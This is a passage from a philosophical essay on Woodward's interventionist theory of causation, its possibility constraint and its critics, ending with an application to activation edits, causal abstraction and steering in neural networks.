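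Woodward doubts this, because one can't specify the stress-energy tensor without referring to the metric. For example, the density of matter is an amount per unit of volume, and the metric determines what the volume is. An intervention on the tensor with respect to the metric would therefore violate M1 to M4, so the dependence between them is arguably not causal, even though it is lawful.

A similar disagreement arises over entangled particles. Physicists can prepare two particles so that their spins, if measured along the same direction, always turn out opposite. If this is written as S₂ = −S₁, setting S₁ changes S₂, so one spin seems to be a cause of the other on the setting view. But physicists usually take the no-signalling theorems to show that nobody can intervene on one spin and use the relationship to control the other. On a possibility-constrained account, one can therefore deny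 that one spin causes the other. Woodward says that most physicists would agree with this denial, though philosophers dispute it.

Letting physics rule out this intervention is presumably consistent with allowing a physically impossible one on the moon, because the two theories differ in what they imply about a clean change. Newtonian theory implies that the tides would change with the moon's pull, but quantum mechanics doesn't imply that the second spin would follow the first. If an experimenter flips the first particle's spin with a magnetic field, the statistics of measurements on the second stay the same.

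An intervention can also be possible but too far-fetched to affect ordinary causal judgements. Van der Galiën describes a case that Woodward takes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A fielder catches a cricket ball heading for a solid brick wall with a window behind it. If an intervention removed the wall, whether the window broke would depend on the catch. Woodward still denies that the catch saved the window, because we shouldn't take the wall's disappearance seriously. He allows that how seriously to take a possibility is a matter of degree and depends partly on people's expectations and customs, but he regards the facts about what would happen with or without the wall as objective.

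### Why Woodward wants a constraint

One reason for a possibility constraint is that it distinguishes causation from other lawful dependence. On a pure setting view, X tends to count as a cause of Y if a law lets one calculate Y from X. Many philosophers of physics, and some physicists, doubt that causal concepts apply straightforwardly to much of fundamental physics, and a possibility constraint fits that doubt. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that earlier states of the universe plainly cause later ones.

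Another reason to require that interventions be possible is to get the direction of causation right. Woodward credits the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock with observing that a formula connecting the moon's pull M and the tides B can be read both ways. If B = kM, then M = B/k, so one can set B, calculate M, and conclude that the tides cause the moon's pull. A possibility constraint blocks this conclusion, because some possible interventions on M would change B, but no possible intervention on B would change M. Without the constraint, the same reasoning would make the present state of the universe a cause of its past, since one could calculate the past from the present by running the laws backwards.

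Pearl could reply that his equations aren't ordinary algebra, since each represents the mechanism that determines the variable on its left. Hitchcock's point counts mainly against the looser view that setting a variable just means plugging in a value and calculating the rest. But one must already know that the moon moves the tides to write Pearl's equation with the tides on the left. Woodward similarly acknowledges that M1 to M4 have the asymmetry built into them "in a sense".

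In the earlier version of the entry, Woodward also worries about defining "possible" too permissively. His theory is meant to explain a causal claim by describing an experiment that would test it. If the experiment breaks enough laws of nature, its outcome becomes so unclear that describing it no longer helps anyone understand the claim. He doesn't say exactly when this happens.

Woodward admits that the notion remains unclear. In the current entry, he grants that there are "obvious worries" about it, which its defenders should acknowledge and which might lead someone to use setting interventions throughout. He keeps the constraint mainly because it seems to lead to better judgments about some causal claims. According to van der Galiën, Woodward also can't give a general account of when a change in a variable is well defined, and often relies on intuition.

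Woodward's wording also leaves it unclear whose knowledge matters. He says that interventions count as possible as long as "we are in possession of" suitable theories. He can't mean this literally, because he holds that causal relations don't depend on what people believe. On a literal reading, a clean intervention on the moon wasn't possible before Newton, so the moon didn't yet cause the tides. More plausibly, it is enough that a well-supported theory could answer the question, whether or not anyone has found it yet. But then it may be hard to tell whether an intervention is impossible or we just haven't found the theory that describes it.

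## Why do critics reject this standard?

Some of Woodward's critics think his notion of a possible intervention is far too permissive, while others would drop the notion and keep only claims about what would happen if the cause were different.

### Birth control pills and epilepsy

Marcellesi, in *Interventionism*, takes Woodward's 2003 definition of a direct cause literally, including the statement that an intervention need only be logically or conceptually possible. Suppose a model has only two variables, whether a woman regularly takes birth control pills and whether she has epilepsy. In some logically possible world, changes in epilepsy systematically follow interventions on pill use. Only a contradiction in its description could rule out such a world, and there doesn't seem to be one. The definition therefore implies that birth control pills are a direct cause of epilepsy, which is false.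 A similar world could be described for almost any two unrelated variables.

Woodward probably meant his definition to concern what would happen if someone could manipulate X repeatedly. Baumgartner notes in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention* that Woodward says this elsewhere in his book. On that reading, if someone intervened on the pills, presumably nothing would happen to epilepsy. Marcellesi anticipates this reply and argues that a counterfactual version of the definition has the same defect.

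The counterfactual version needs some way to pick out which possible worlds matter, and logical possibility doesn't supply one. If Y has to change in only one logically possible world where the intervention occurs, the pills still cause epilepsy. If Y has to change in every such world, nothing causes anything, because there is also a logically possible world in which someone turns the rotary switch past 90 degrees and the lamp stays dark.

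Marcellesi rejects the proposal to repair the standard by requiring that the intervention be possible under the actual laws of nature. He also rejects conceptual and metaphysical possibility as replacements. The laws of physics don't determine how human brains respond to hormones, since evolution could have gone differently, so a world with our laws might contain people who develop epilepsy when they take the pill. The requirement is therefore still too weak for this case. It is also too strong for the moon, which might no longer count as a cause of the tides.

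The philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals offers a better repair. Lewis checks only the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, and his measure of similarity gives most weight to avoiding large violations of actual laws. In the most similar worlds where a woman starts taking the pill, people have our biology, so the pill doesn't give her epilepsy. Marcellesi concedes that this might work but objects that it relies on laws of nature. Part of the appeal of Woodward's theory was that it explained causation without them. Someone willing to rely on laws could choose a theory like Tim Maudlin's or Ned Hall's, which, unlike Woodward's, explains causation in non-causal terms.

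In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers a similar proposal to replace interventionist counterfactuals with laws. If patients would be more likely to recover when assigned a certain drug, he expects biochemistry to explain why. But this doesn't show that we can describe the mechanisms without using counterfactuals again, which he considers an open question. His reply defends counterfactuals better than it defends a theory without laws. Since Woodward now requires an empirically grounded theory that determines what would happen, he seems to have accepted much of the burden that Marcellesi describes.

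One could instead consult the causal model for the variables and count only the results that follow from its equations. Marcellesi objects that this makes the definition viciously circular. To calculate what an intervention on P does to E, one needs the equation for E, and the definition was supposed to settle whether P appears in that equation. Woodward usually answers charges of circularity by pointing out that one can check whether something is an intervention on X without knowing whether X causes Y. That doesn't help here, because the circularity arises later, when one works out the intervention's result. The circularity would do less harm if the equations came from another source, as they do for a trained network.

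### When no intervention is possible

If no intervention on X is possible, in any sense of "possible", the claim that X causes Y might be false or might have no truth value. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner finds that the wording of Woodward's definition allows different answers, and he tests four readings of it on three simple claims.

One example critics give is the claim that every variable causes itself. Almost everyone considers this claim false, yet nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, because whatever changes X changes X directly.

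The other two claims come from the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers hold that a mental state, such as a decision, depends on a brain state without being identical to it, and can't change unless the brain state does. Suppose the decision is followed by another mental state, which depends in the same way on a later brain state. These philosophers want to say that the decision causes both later states.

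But an intervention on the decision with respect to the later brain state would have to be independent of the earlier brain state, because the earlier state also causes the later one. This is impossible, since every change in the decision comes with a change in the earlier brain state. One can intervene on the decision with respect to the later mental state, because the earlier brain state doesn't itself cause that mental state. But the definition of a direct cause seems to require holding the earlier brain state fixed during the intervention, which nobody can do.

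| What the definition says on each reading | X causes itself | The decision causes the later brain state | The decision causes the later mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y changes if an intervention on X occurs and the other variables stay fixed (true by default if this can't happen) | True | True | True |
| An intervention on X is possible, and Y changes if the other variables stay fixed | False | False | True |
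| An intervention on X is possible with the other variables fixed, and Y changes | False | False | False |
| The claim is true or false only if such an intervention is possible | No truth value | No truth value | No truth value |

Someone who believes in this kind of mental causation wants "false" in the first column and "true" in the other two, but no reading gives that result. Baumgartner suspects that people get it by switching between readings as needed.

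He thinks that in 2003 Woodward meant the reading that requires all the conditions together. As Baumgartner formalises it, this reading requires only a possible situation in which the intervention occurs, the other variables stay fixed and Y changes, so it does not exclude the world in which pills cause epilepsy.

According to Baumgartner, Woodward had moved by 2008, without saying so, to the view that a causal claim has no clear meaning unless a suitable intervention is possible. Baumgartner also describes a milder version, on which interventionism can't judge claims for which no suitable intervention is possible, but another theory of causation might. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some people consider claims like the one about ravens "if not false, at least unclear", which doesn't settle the matter.

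Strandin sets out what defenders of any theory that ties causation to manipulation can say when nobody can manipulate a supposed cause. They can count the causal claim as trivially true, call it meaningless, or insist that the cause is manipulable in the sense the theory needs. They can also require only that other events of the same type be manipulable.

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price took a related approach to the San Francisco earthquake of 1989. Nobody can push continental plates around, but seismologists can simulate their movements, and they held that the simulation resembles the real situation in the respects that matter. Woodward objects that small models often fail to behave like the large systems they imitate, because processes the models leave out become important at full size. We can't know that a model is a fair substitute unless we already know that the same causal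 processes are at work in both. This is a serious problem for Menzies and Price, who wanted to explain causation without using causal notions, but less serious for someone who only wants evidence about an event that nobody can produce.

### Do interventions add anything?

Reutlinger (2012) argues in *Getting Rid of Interventions* that Woodward faces a dilemma if interventions need only be logically possible. One can then say what causal claims mean without mentioning interventions, which makes Woodward's theory just another counterfactual theory of causation. If Woodward insists that he needs them, merely logically possible interventions lead to wrong answers about which counterfactuals are true.

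Both options are uncomfortable in the moon example. Woodward calculates the tides without considering what moved the moon. If the process that moved it does matter, we have to imagine a world where that process occurs. But if every physically possible process also disturbs the tides by some other route, then a world where the moon moves without that disturbance has different laws from ours, and it is unclear why its tides should still obey Newton's. Strandin complains that Woodward treats a possible intervention sometimes as a process and sometimes as a calculation, and the complaint applies here too. The calculation gives a clear answer about the tides, but it makes the process look unnecessary.

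Reutlinger would keep the idea of setting a variable to a value but drop the conditions on how it is set. On his proposal, X causes Y if Y changes when a miracle (an event that breaks an actual law) sets X to different values, so nobody needs to ask whether the change is possible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward replies that this proposal doesn't reproduce all of his own theory's judgments, such as those about the ravens and the stress-energy tensor. He accepts that these differences count in his favour only if one agrees with him about those cases.

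The reply shows that it matters whether one limits what can be set, but not that the imagined process contributes anything in cases like the moon's, where both theories give the same answer. Reutlinger also complains, in his book *A Theory of Causation in the Social and Biological Sciences*, that interventionists never say explicitly what makes their counterfactuals true. Woodward appeals to well-supported theories to explain how we find out whether a counterfactual is true, which may not satisfy someone who wants to know what makes it true.

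### Lewis's small miracles

Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, agrees that miracles can replace interventions, but he wants the replacement for a different reason. Lewis hoped to explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward gave up on that hope, but Glynn argues that it is still reasonable.

To decide whether event e would have happened without event c, Lewis considers worlds that match ours until just before c, when a small miracle prevents c, and that follow the actual laws afterwards. He tries to derive this choice from his measure of similarity, which gives most weight to avoiding large, widespread miracles, then to matching as much of our history exactly as possible, and then to avoiding small miracles. If the laws are deterministic, a world without c and without any miracle would differ from ours throughout its history. A world where a small miracle prevented c but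 which then returned to our history would need a large miracle to erase the many traces of the change.

In an undated draft of the paper, Glynn discusses two of Woodward's examples in which Lewis's measure seems to rank the wrong world as closest. One has the same structure as a case in which a drop in air pressure makes a thousand barometers fall and also brings a storm. Stopping each barometer separately would take a thousand small miracles, which add up to a large one. A single small miracle that prevents the drop in pressure would also keep all the barometers from falling, so the world with that miracle is closer on Lewis's measure. That world has no storm, so the measure implies that there would have been no storm if none of the barometers had fallen, which makes their falling a cause of the storm. Woodward avoids this result because he doesn't count preventing the drop in pressure as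 an intervention on the barometers, since it affects the storm by a route that bypasses them.

In the other example, a driver misses a freeway exit on the right because the car is in the left lane, and so arrives late for an appointment. If the miracle happens just as the exit appears, the car jumps instantly into the right lane. Other drivers may swerve or crash into it, and the driver may miss the exit anyway. Woodward's conditions rule out such side effects, so his intervention has to include further miracles that suppress them.

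Glynn stipulates the right worlds instead of deriving them from a general measure of similarity. A miracle removes each supposed cause at the time when it would have happened, and everything before that time stays the same, so the pressure still drops and the storm still occurs. For the driver, he also allows us to hold fixed some actual events and absences between the cause and the effect, with further miracles if necessary. These can include the facts that nobody crashed and nobody swerved. The driver then takes the exit and arrives on time, so being in the left lane counts as a cause of being late.

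This recipe doesn't mention causes, and the extra set is useful beyond the driver case. Suppose one gunman kills a victim whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. Without the first shot, the victim would still have died, but if we also hold fixed that the second gunman didn't shoot, the victim survives. Woodward himself holds the second gunman's behaviour fixed in such cases.

Woodward still doubts that miracles can replace interventions everywhere. He asks how someone could describe all the causal routes in a model, or know where to insert the miracles, without already having causal information. Glynn answers that, for single events, the timing of the events determines where the miracles go. But he states his final analysis only for cases where the cause is a single event, and it is less clear how it would apply to models whose variables have no definite times.

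Lewis's account and the interventionist account also differ in their logic. Suppose the rotary switch is at 30 degrees, and someone says that the lamp would be off if the switch were at 31 degrees or at 120. If the world with the switch at 31 degrees is more similar to ours, Lewis counts this as true, because only the most similar world matters and the lamp is off there. An interventionist counts it as false, because the lamp would have to be off at both settings, and at 120 degrees it is on. Woodward takes differences like this as evidence that interventions and miracles aren't simply interchangeable. He also suggests that Lewis's measure of similarity works as well as it does because it roughly picks out the relationships that would survive an intervention.

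Neither Reutlinger nor Glynn rejects a causal claim because the change it describes is physically impossible, and the changes in their own accounts are miracles. Glynn points out that in a deterministic world, even an ordinary intervention that didn't actually happen would have been a miracle, given the actual laws and initial conditions. So if their objections succeed, causal claims can still describe at least as many impossible changes as Woodward allows.

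### When a manipulation has more than one result

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin and the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán require more than Woodward does. They work with potential outcomes, defining a treatment's effect on a person as the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and their outcome without it. They therefore need a clear idea of what it would be for the same person to have the other value of the variable.

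According to Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these authors consider a causal claim defective or unclear if nobody can say what manipulating the cause would involve. Their examples include race, gender and species membership. They don't object to causes that are merely beyond our power to change, so they can accept the moon as a cause of the tides.

Defenders of the standard would usually replace an unclear cause with one that a researcher can change. Nobody knows what it would mean to change a job applicant's race and leave the applicant otherwise the same. But a researcher can send employers identical applications under different names and see whether the race they infer from the name affects who gets an interview. This answers a narrower question than whether race affects hiring, and someone interested in the broader question may reasonably feel that the researcher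 has changed the subject.

A related problem arises when there are several ways to change the cause and they have different effects. Take a simplified model of cholesterol, in which total cholesterol T is the sum of two kinds, L and H, and the risk of heart disease R rises with one and falls with the other:

T = L + H and R = L − H.

Raising total cholesterol (T) by 1 through L raises the risk by 1, but raising it by 1 through H lowers the risk by 1. The effect of total cholesterol on the risk is therefore undefined until someone specifies how T is to change.

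Pearl's setting interventions can avoid both problems because they need only the model's equations, but the calculation may answer the wrong question. In the cholesterol model, setting T means deleting the equation T = L + H and leaving L and H unchanged. R depends only on L and H, so the calculated effect of T is zero. This result doesn't help a doctor, whose treatment must change L, H or both. A careful modeller would probably not treat T as a separate variable, since the sum is true by definition and describes no mechanism that one could disrupt. The setting view gives a definite answer only because the choice of variables has already determined what the question means.

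Woodward is closer to Holland and Rubin than to Pearl on ravens and similar cases, but in the moon case he requires only a theory that predicts what would happen. The stricter demand seems right for planning a treatment, because a patient can only receive a specific treatment. It is less obviously right as a condition for a causal claim to be true.

### The charge of operationalism

Cartwright thinks that Woodward's theory confuses causation with one way of testing for it. She calls the theory operationalist, after the view that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. A strict operationalist would define temperature as whatever a certain thermometer measures, and would say that it makes no sense to talk of temperature where nobody can use that thermometer. Cartwright argues that Woodward likewise ignores other ways of finding causal relations and withholds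 the word "cause" where "our test cannot be applied".

Woodward replies that a causal claim needs only a true counterfactual about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. He also accepts that people can find causes without intervening, and thinks his account helps explain which ways of doing so are reliable. One such method uses an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. For example, researchers can compare men with different draft lottery numbers to estimate how military service affects later earnings. The lottery provides a kind of natural intervention on military service, though no researcher ran it.

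This is a good answer to the charge that causation disappears wherever experiments are impossible. But it assumes that counterfactuals have definite truth values even when nobody can do the experiment, and critics like Reutlinger ask Woodward to explain that assumption.

Cartwright also objects that Woodward gives one criterion for causation priority over all others. She thinks whether something is a cause may depend on several criteria, such as whether it is next to its effect in space and time or transfers energy to it, and that their importance varies from case to case. Woodward agrees that he uses a single criterion, but asks for a realistic case where another criterion clearly gives a better answer. He doesn't think Cartwright has provided an uncontroversial one.

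The criteria do sometimes disagree. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, no energy passes from the gardener to the plant, so by a theory based on energy transfer, the failure didn't cause the death. On Woodward's theory it did, because the plant would have lived if an intervention had made the gardener water it. Most people would probably agree with Woodward, but the example shows only that energy transfer isn't always necessary for causation. Cartwright could accept that, since she doesn't claim that any one criterion is always decisive.

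### Truth and discovery

Another objection concerns how Woodward defines causation and intervention in terms of each other. In his paper on these definitions, Baumgartner grants that they are informative but argues that nobody could use them to discover a cause. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter must establish that some variable I₁ is an intervention on X. This requires I₁ to cause X, so by Woodward's definition there must be a possible intervention I₂ on I₁. Establishing that I₂ is an intervention requires a further variable I₃, and so on. Checking that I₁ does not affect Y except through X starts another regress of the same kind.

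An experimenter could try to stop the regress by relying on earlier causal knowledge or by assuming that something is an intervention. Baumgartner argues that neither works if Woodward's definitions have to support the whole procedure. He still regards intervening as one of the best ways to find causes. Pearl avoids the regress because he treats causation as a basic notion instead of defining it through interventions.

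In practice, an experimenter who assigns patients to a drug by tossing a coin assumes, without investigating further, that the toss determines the assignment and affects recovery only through that assignment. This assumption is sensible, but the reasons for it come from what we know about coins and hospitals, not from a definition of causation.

Woodward might accept this division of labour. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015), he defends his theory as a contribution to scientific method and not as a set of claims about the metaphysics of causation. Strandin argues that the theory's circularity prevents it from defining causation, but he keeps a part that gives a sufficient condition for causation and explains how people learn about causes by manipulating things.

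If Woodward is only describing good method, objections about what causation is count less against him. These include Marcellesi's example of the pills, Baumgartner's four readings, and the arguments by Reutlinger and Glynn that one can state the truth conditions of causal claims without interventions. But Baumgartner's regress and the demand for a well-specified manipulation still apply, because both concern what an experiment can show, even though Holland, Rubin and Hernán present their demand as a point about meaning. Cartwright accuses Woodward of operationalism because she thinks he treats a good test for causation as an account of what causation is.

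## Does setting an unreachable activation count as a possible intervention?

Woodward now counts an intervention as possible if a well-supported theory gives a coherent description of it and determines what would follow from it. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't discuss neural networks, so the argument for applying this standard to activations isn't his. If that argument is right, setting an activation to an unreachable value is usually a possible intervention. The exceptions come from how a researcher defines the variable, and some arise even when an input could produce the state.

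### The edit happens and has one answer

In the two-unit network, h1 and h2 both copy the input, and y = h1 + 3·ReLU(h1 − h2). When a researcher runs it on x = 0 and sets h1 to 1, the code writes a 1 into the memory that held h1, and the computer continues with the next operation. Woodward accepts an intervention on the moon that perhaps no physical process could carry out, so he has no obvious reason to reject one that a computer can actually carry out.

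No input can produce the pair (1, 0) in the unedited network. But Woodward's condition M1 requires an intervention to replace a variable's usual causes rather than work through them.

A researcher who sets an activation changes a number that a running program stores at a certain step. The weights stay the same, so the later layers apply the same formula as before. One might object that a network is a mathematical function and that nobody can intervene on a function. If the first half of the network always gives h1 = h2, then a machine that holds (1, 0) isn't computing that function. That is true, but Pearl's interventions also replace an equation and so produce a slightly different model.

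Those layers also supply the answer that Woodward's standard requires, because they give an output for any state. For (1, 0), the output is 4. Physicists had to discover and test the theory that predicts what a different moon would do, but here the equations are the program itself, so a researcher can check the prediction by running it. One practical limit is the size of the numbers a computer can store. A common 16-bit format can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a very large edit turns into infinity, and later steps may return an error value instead of a score.

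Suppose a researcher steers a model only on prompts it is likely to refuse. This might seem similar to the experimenter checking the air pressure before setting the barometer, and it arguably breaks condition M3, because the prompt influences both the edit and the output. Choosing which patients to treat in this way would spoil a comparison between the treated and the untreated. But the researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the edit, so any difference in the output comes from the edit.

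### Unreachable combinations are normal in causal experiments

A working barometer doesn't read low while the pressure is high, because the pressure determines the reading. An experimenter can create that combination by pushing the needle down on a clear day, which makes it possible to test whether a low reading causes storms. If no storm follows, a low reading alone isn't enough to cause one.

Pearl's firing squad example, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers work through in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), has the same feature. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Each step happens exactly when the one before it does, so either all of them happen or none do. To find out what would have happened if rifleman A hadn't fired, Pearl would set A to "doesn't fire" and leave the order and the signal as they were. Rifleman B still fires,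 so the prisoner still dies. The original equations never allow one rifleman to fire without the other, but this is a textbook use of an intervention. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explicitly assume that one can set variables to values with zero probability in the population.

A more general argument supports the same conclusion, though none of these authors applies it to networks. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that an intervention affects only what lies downstream of the variable. Changing an activation in a network leaves the input as it was, so the two no longer match. This is true even of copying a whole layer from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. The layer's state is reachable, but no unedited run combines it with the Colosseum prompt. Anyone who rejects edits because they create combinations that the unedited network can't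 produce would have to reject every edit that changes an activation.

They could reply that only h1 and h2 have to be compatible, because the later layers take only those two as input. This is fair, but it gives up the general principle, and they would still have to explain why h1 and h2 must agree with each other when neither has to agree with x.

The problem comes up less often outside computing because most variables there have their own background influences. Two people with the same schooling can earn different incomes, so a sociologist can find most combinations of schooling and income without intervening. A network's activations depend almost entirely on its input, so changing only some of them nearly always puts the network in a state that no input could produce.

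### Direct causes

Woodward's test for a direct cause makes these combinations hard to avoid. To test whether h1 directly causes y, a researcher must change h1 while holding h2 fixed. No input can do this, because every input gives h1 and h2 the same value.

Imagine three networks with these hidden units but different output formulas. All three return x on every input.

| h1, h2 | y = h1 | y = h2 | y = h1 + 3·ReLU(h1 − h2) | Does some input produce the pair? |
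|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

In the first network only h1 is a direct cause of y, and in the second only h2 is. In the third both are, since moving h1 from 0 to 1 with h2 held at 0 changes y from 0 to 4, and moving h2 from 0 to −1 with h1 held at 0 changes y from 0 to 3. The three formulas agree on every reachable pair, so we can't detect these differences using reachable pairs alone. If interventions had to stay within reachable states, no hidden unit would count as a direct cause under Woodward's test, even in a network whose output formula is y = h1.

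Woodward accepts such combinations when a geneticist holds a backup gene off and turns off the main one, so he would need a special reason to reject them in neural networks.

### Quantities that others define

Some settings are impossible. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of a model where total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Standard causal models allow researchers to set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and total cholesterol to 180 at once, but no patient could have these levels, because 120 and 70 add up to 190.

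Their solution adds to the model a set of states that satisfy its non-causal constraints. A claim about an intervention is then true if it holds in every state that satisfies both the constraints and the remaining equations. If no such state exists, every claim about the result is true by default, including both "the patient would recover" and "the patient would not recover", so a researcher learns nothing from either. Setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, by contrast, has a single result, 4.

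An analogous mistake with the two-unit network would be to set the sum s = h1 + h2 to 2 while holding both units at 0. No contents of memory would count as doing this. Both h1 = h2 and s = h1 + h2 hold on every input, but the first holds only because of the network's weights, while the second would hold with any weights. If an edit breaks an equation that different weights could have made false, the equation describes a mechanism, and an intervention can override it.

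Interventions can also be tested by doing them in different orders. According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023), when two interventions each fix a variable at a constant, their order doesn't matter if they target different variables, and the later one undoes the earlier if they target the same variable. Setting h1 and setting h2 pass this test, but setting h1 and setting s don't. Starting from (0, 0), setting s to 2 by changing h2 and then setting h1 to 1 gives (1, 2). The opposite order gives (1, 1).

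A sum can still serve as a variable in a different set. If the researcher describes the network by the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h1 − h2, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other. For example, setting s = 1 and d = 1 gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Distributed alignment search relies on this when it swaps learned coordinates between runs. Grant and colleagues describe these coordinates as produced by an invertible matrix. Each coordinate may mix many neurons, but because the matrix is invertible, a researcher can set one coordinate while holding the others fixed.

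Length and direction are harder to handle because researchers often want to discuss them alongside individual neurons. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and by its distance and angle from the origin. A modeller can change the horizontal coordinate by sliding the point sideways, moving it along the line through the origin, or rotating it. To specify which, the modeller "disconnects" some variables from their usual equations so that they can adjust to satisfy the constraints.

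These options give very different outputs in the two-unit network. On the input x = 5, the state is (5, 5) and the output is 5. A researcher could then set h1 to 7 in three ways:

| What stays fixed | New h1, h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | 7, 5 | 13 |
| The direction of the vector | 7, 7 | 7 |
| The length of the vector | 7, 1 | 25 |

The length is √50, or about 7.07, so setting h1 to 8 is an impossible intervention if the length is held fixed, but a possible one if the length can change.

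### Memory slots and descriptions of what they hold

An attention layer computes a list of positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from several tokens. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three tokens carry the numbers 10, 4 and 1. The average is 7.9. A researcher then sets the first weight to 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

If the variables are three places in memory, this is a possible intervention, and the layer's output becomes 0.9. If the variable is how the layer divides its attention among the tokens, the edit isn't a possible intervention, because shares of a whole must add up to 1 and these add up to 0.3. To change the shares, the researcher would have to rescale the remaining weights to 2/3 and 1/3, which would make the output 3. Both experiments are legitimate, but they measure different effects, and it would be a mistake to report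 0.9 as the effect of moving attention away from the first token.

The same distinction applies to setting a ReLU's output to −1. The memory can hold −1, and later layers can read it. But if the variable is defined as "the input if positive, and otherwise 0", it can't have the value −1. Similarly, a researcher can overwrite a normalised vector with one ten times as long, but the result is no longer normalised.

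Treating everything as a memory slot makes a contradictory sum possible only if the computer stores the sum separately from its parts. The residual stream is a running total that the computer does store separately, so a researcher can overwrite it and leave every earlier layer's output as it was. Total cholesterol is also a sum, but it isn't stored anywhere apart from the LDL and HDL in the blood, so a researcher can't change it while leaving its parts as they were.

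### Concepts that many activations could realise

A request to change total cholesterol is coherent but incomplete, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol changes. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their invented example, there are two ways to set the total to a medium level, and the probability of heart disease is 0.8 with one and 0.1 with the other. Without more information, they would accept giving the whole range of effects, weighting the possibilities by their prior probabilities, or answering "can't tell". Reporting only one of the two numbers would be misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would mislead in this way, because researchers couldn't tell from its results that the effect depended on how they changed the total.

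Ambiguity isn't always harmful. In another version of the example, the risk depends only on the total, so both ways of reaching the medium level give a risk of 0.3. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is then determinate, though its effect on a separate disease that HDL causes is still ambiguous.

Spirtes and Scheines had medicine in mind, but their point also applies to claims that a researcher has set a concept inside a network. In the two-unit network, someone might treat the average of h1 and h2 as the network's estimate of its input and set it to 1. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all have this average, but they produce outputs of 1, 8 and 0. An experimenter who always set the average the same way would see only one of these outputs and would not learn that the others were possible.

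Researchers may want to make a real model "believe" that the Colosseum is in Paris, or to raise its "honesty". Many different vectors, at different layers and strengths, might count as doing so. Unlike "add four times this vector at layer 12", "raise the model's honesty" isn't a well-specified intervention until the researcher either says which activations count or shows that the choice doesn't affect the result. Grant and colleagues describe an idealised case in which the choice wouldn't matter because part of an activation affects a later computation only through the signs of its numbers. All ways of making the signs positive then have the same effect on that computation.

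The request is ambiguous even among reachable activations, because two ordinary prompts may both express the thought that the Colosseum is in Paris but produce different activations.

### Allowed interventions in causal abstraction

Researchers who claim that a network implements an algorithm often use the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. A function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and an associated function ω translates edits to the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed edit i,

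τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the edit and then running the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm is "store the input as N, then output N", and τ takes the value of N from h1. Setting both hidden units to 1 translates to setting N to 1, and the network and the algorithm both output 1. Setting only h1 to 1 when x = 0 also translates to setting N to 1, but the network then outputs 4 and the algorithm outputs 1. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of the network if every allowed edit to the hidden units sets both to the same value, but not if edits to h1 alone are also allowed.

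In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern define abstraction relative to a set of allowed interventions. In one of their examples, a high-level model fails as an abstraction because of certain low-level interventions, but disallowing these gives what they call a "sensible and useful" abstraction. They also define a strong version, which covers all interventions on the high-level model and the largest suitable set of low-level ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the allowed sets as a way to keep only the interventions that one can abstract. However, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that allowing only a sparse set of interventions weakens the connection between the two models.

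The choice of allowed edits is therefore part of the hypothesis. It is true that the network copies its input when one sets both units together, but false that it does so when one sets h1 in any way. It is reasonable to make only the first claim. But a researcher who disallows edits after seeing them fail can make an algorithm look much better supported than it is.

Disallowing an edit also doesn't show that it is impossible. Beckers and colleagues say that disallowed interventions are, intuitively, ones that aren't meaningful or that nobody can perform, and they suggest treating them as interventions with no solution. This fits an intervention that sets a sum to a value that contradicts its parts, but anyone can set h1 alone and get a result of 4.

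The theory doesn't in general confine researchers to reachable states. An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that these interventions use only values that actual inputs produce. This restricts each value but not the combination, so copying h1 = 1 into the run x = 0 is an interchange intervention. The theory also includes recursive interchange interventions, which take their values from runs that were already edited. In the two-unit network, the ReLU term's inner value h1 − h2 is 0 on every input but becomes 1 after that edit. Copying this 1 into another run gives a single variable a value that no input produces.

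### Which input would have given this value?

Someone who finds (1, 0) unacceptable may be interpreting the counterfactual differently. "What would y have been if h1 had been 1?" can mean "What happens if we set h1 to 1?" or "What would y have been on an input that made h1 equal to 1?" The second reading is called backtracking because it traces a change back to its causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formally define backtracking as changing the background conditions while leaving the equations alone, whereas an intervention changes the equations under the same background conditions.

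Starting from x = 0, the two readings disagree even for a value that inputs can produce. Setting h1 to 1 gives y = 4, but the input that makes h1 equal to 1 is x = 1, where y is 1. For the pair (1, 0), only the intervention gives an answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe almost exactly this case. If an equation sets one variable equal to another, no background conditions can make them differ, so a backtracking counterfactual in which they differ has no solution.

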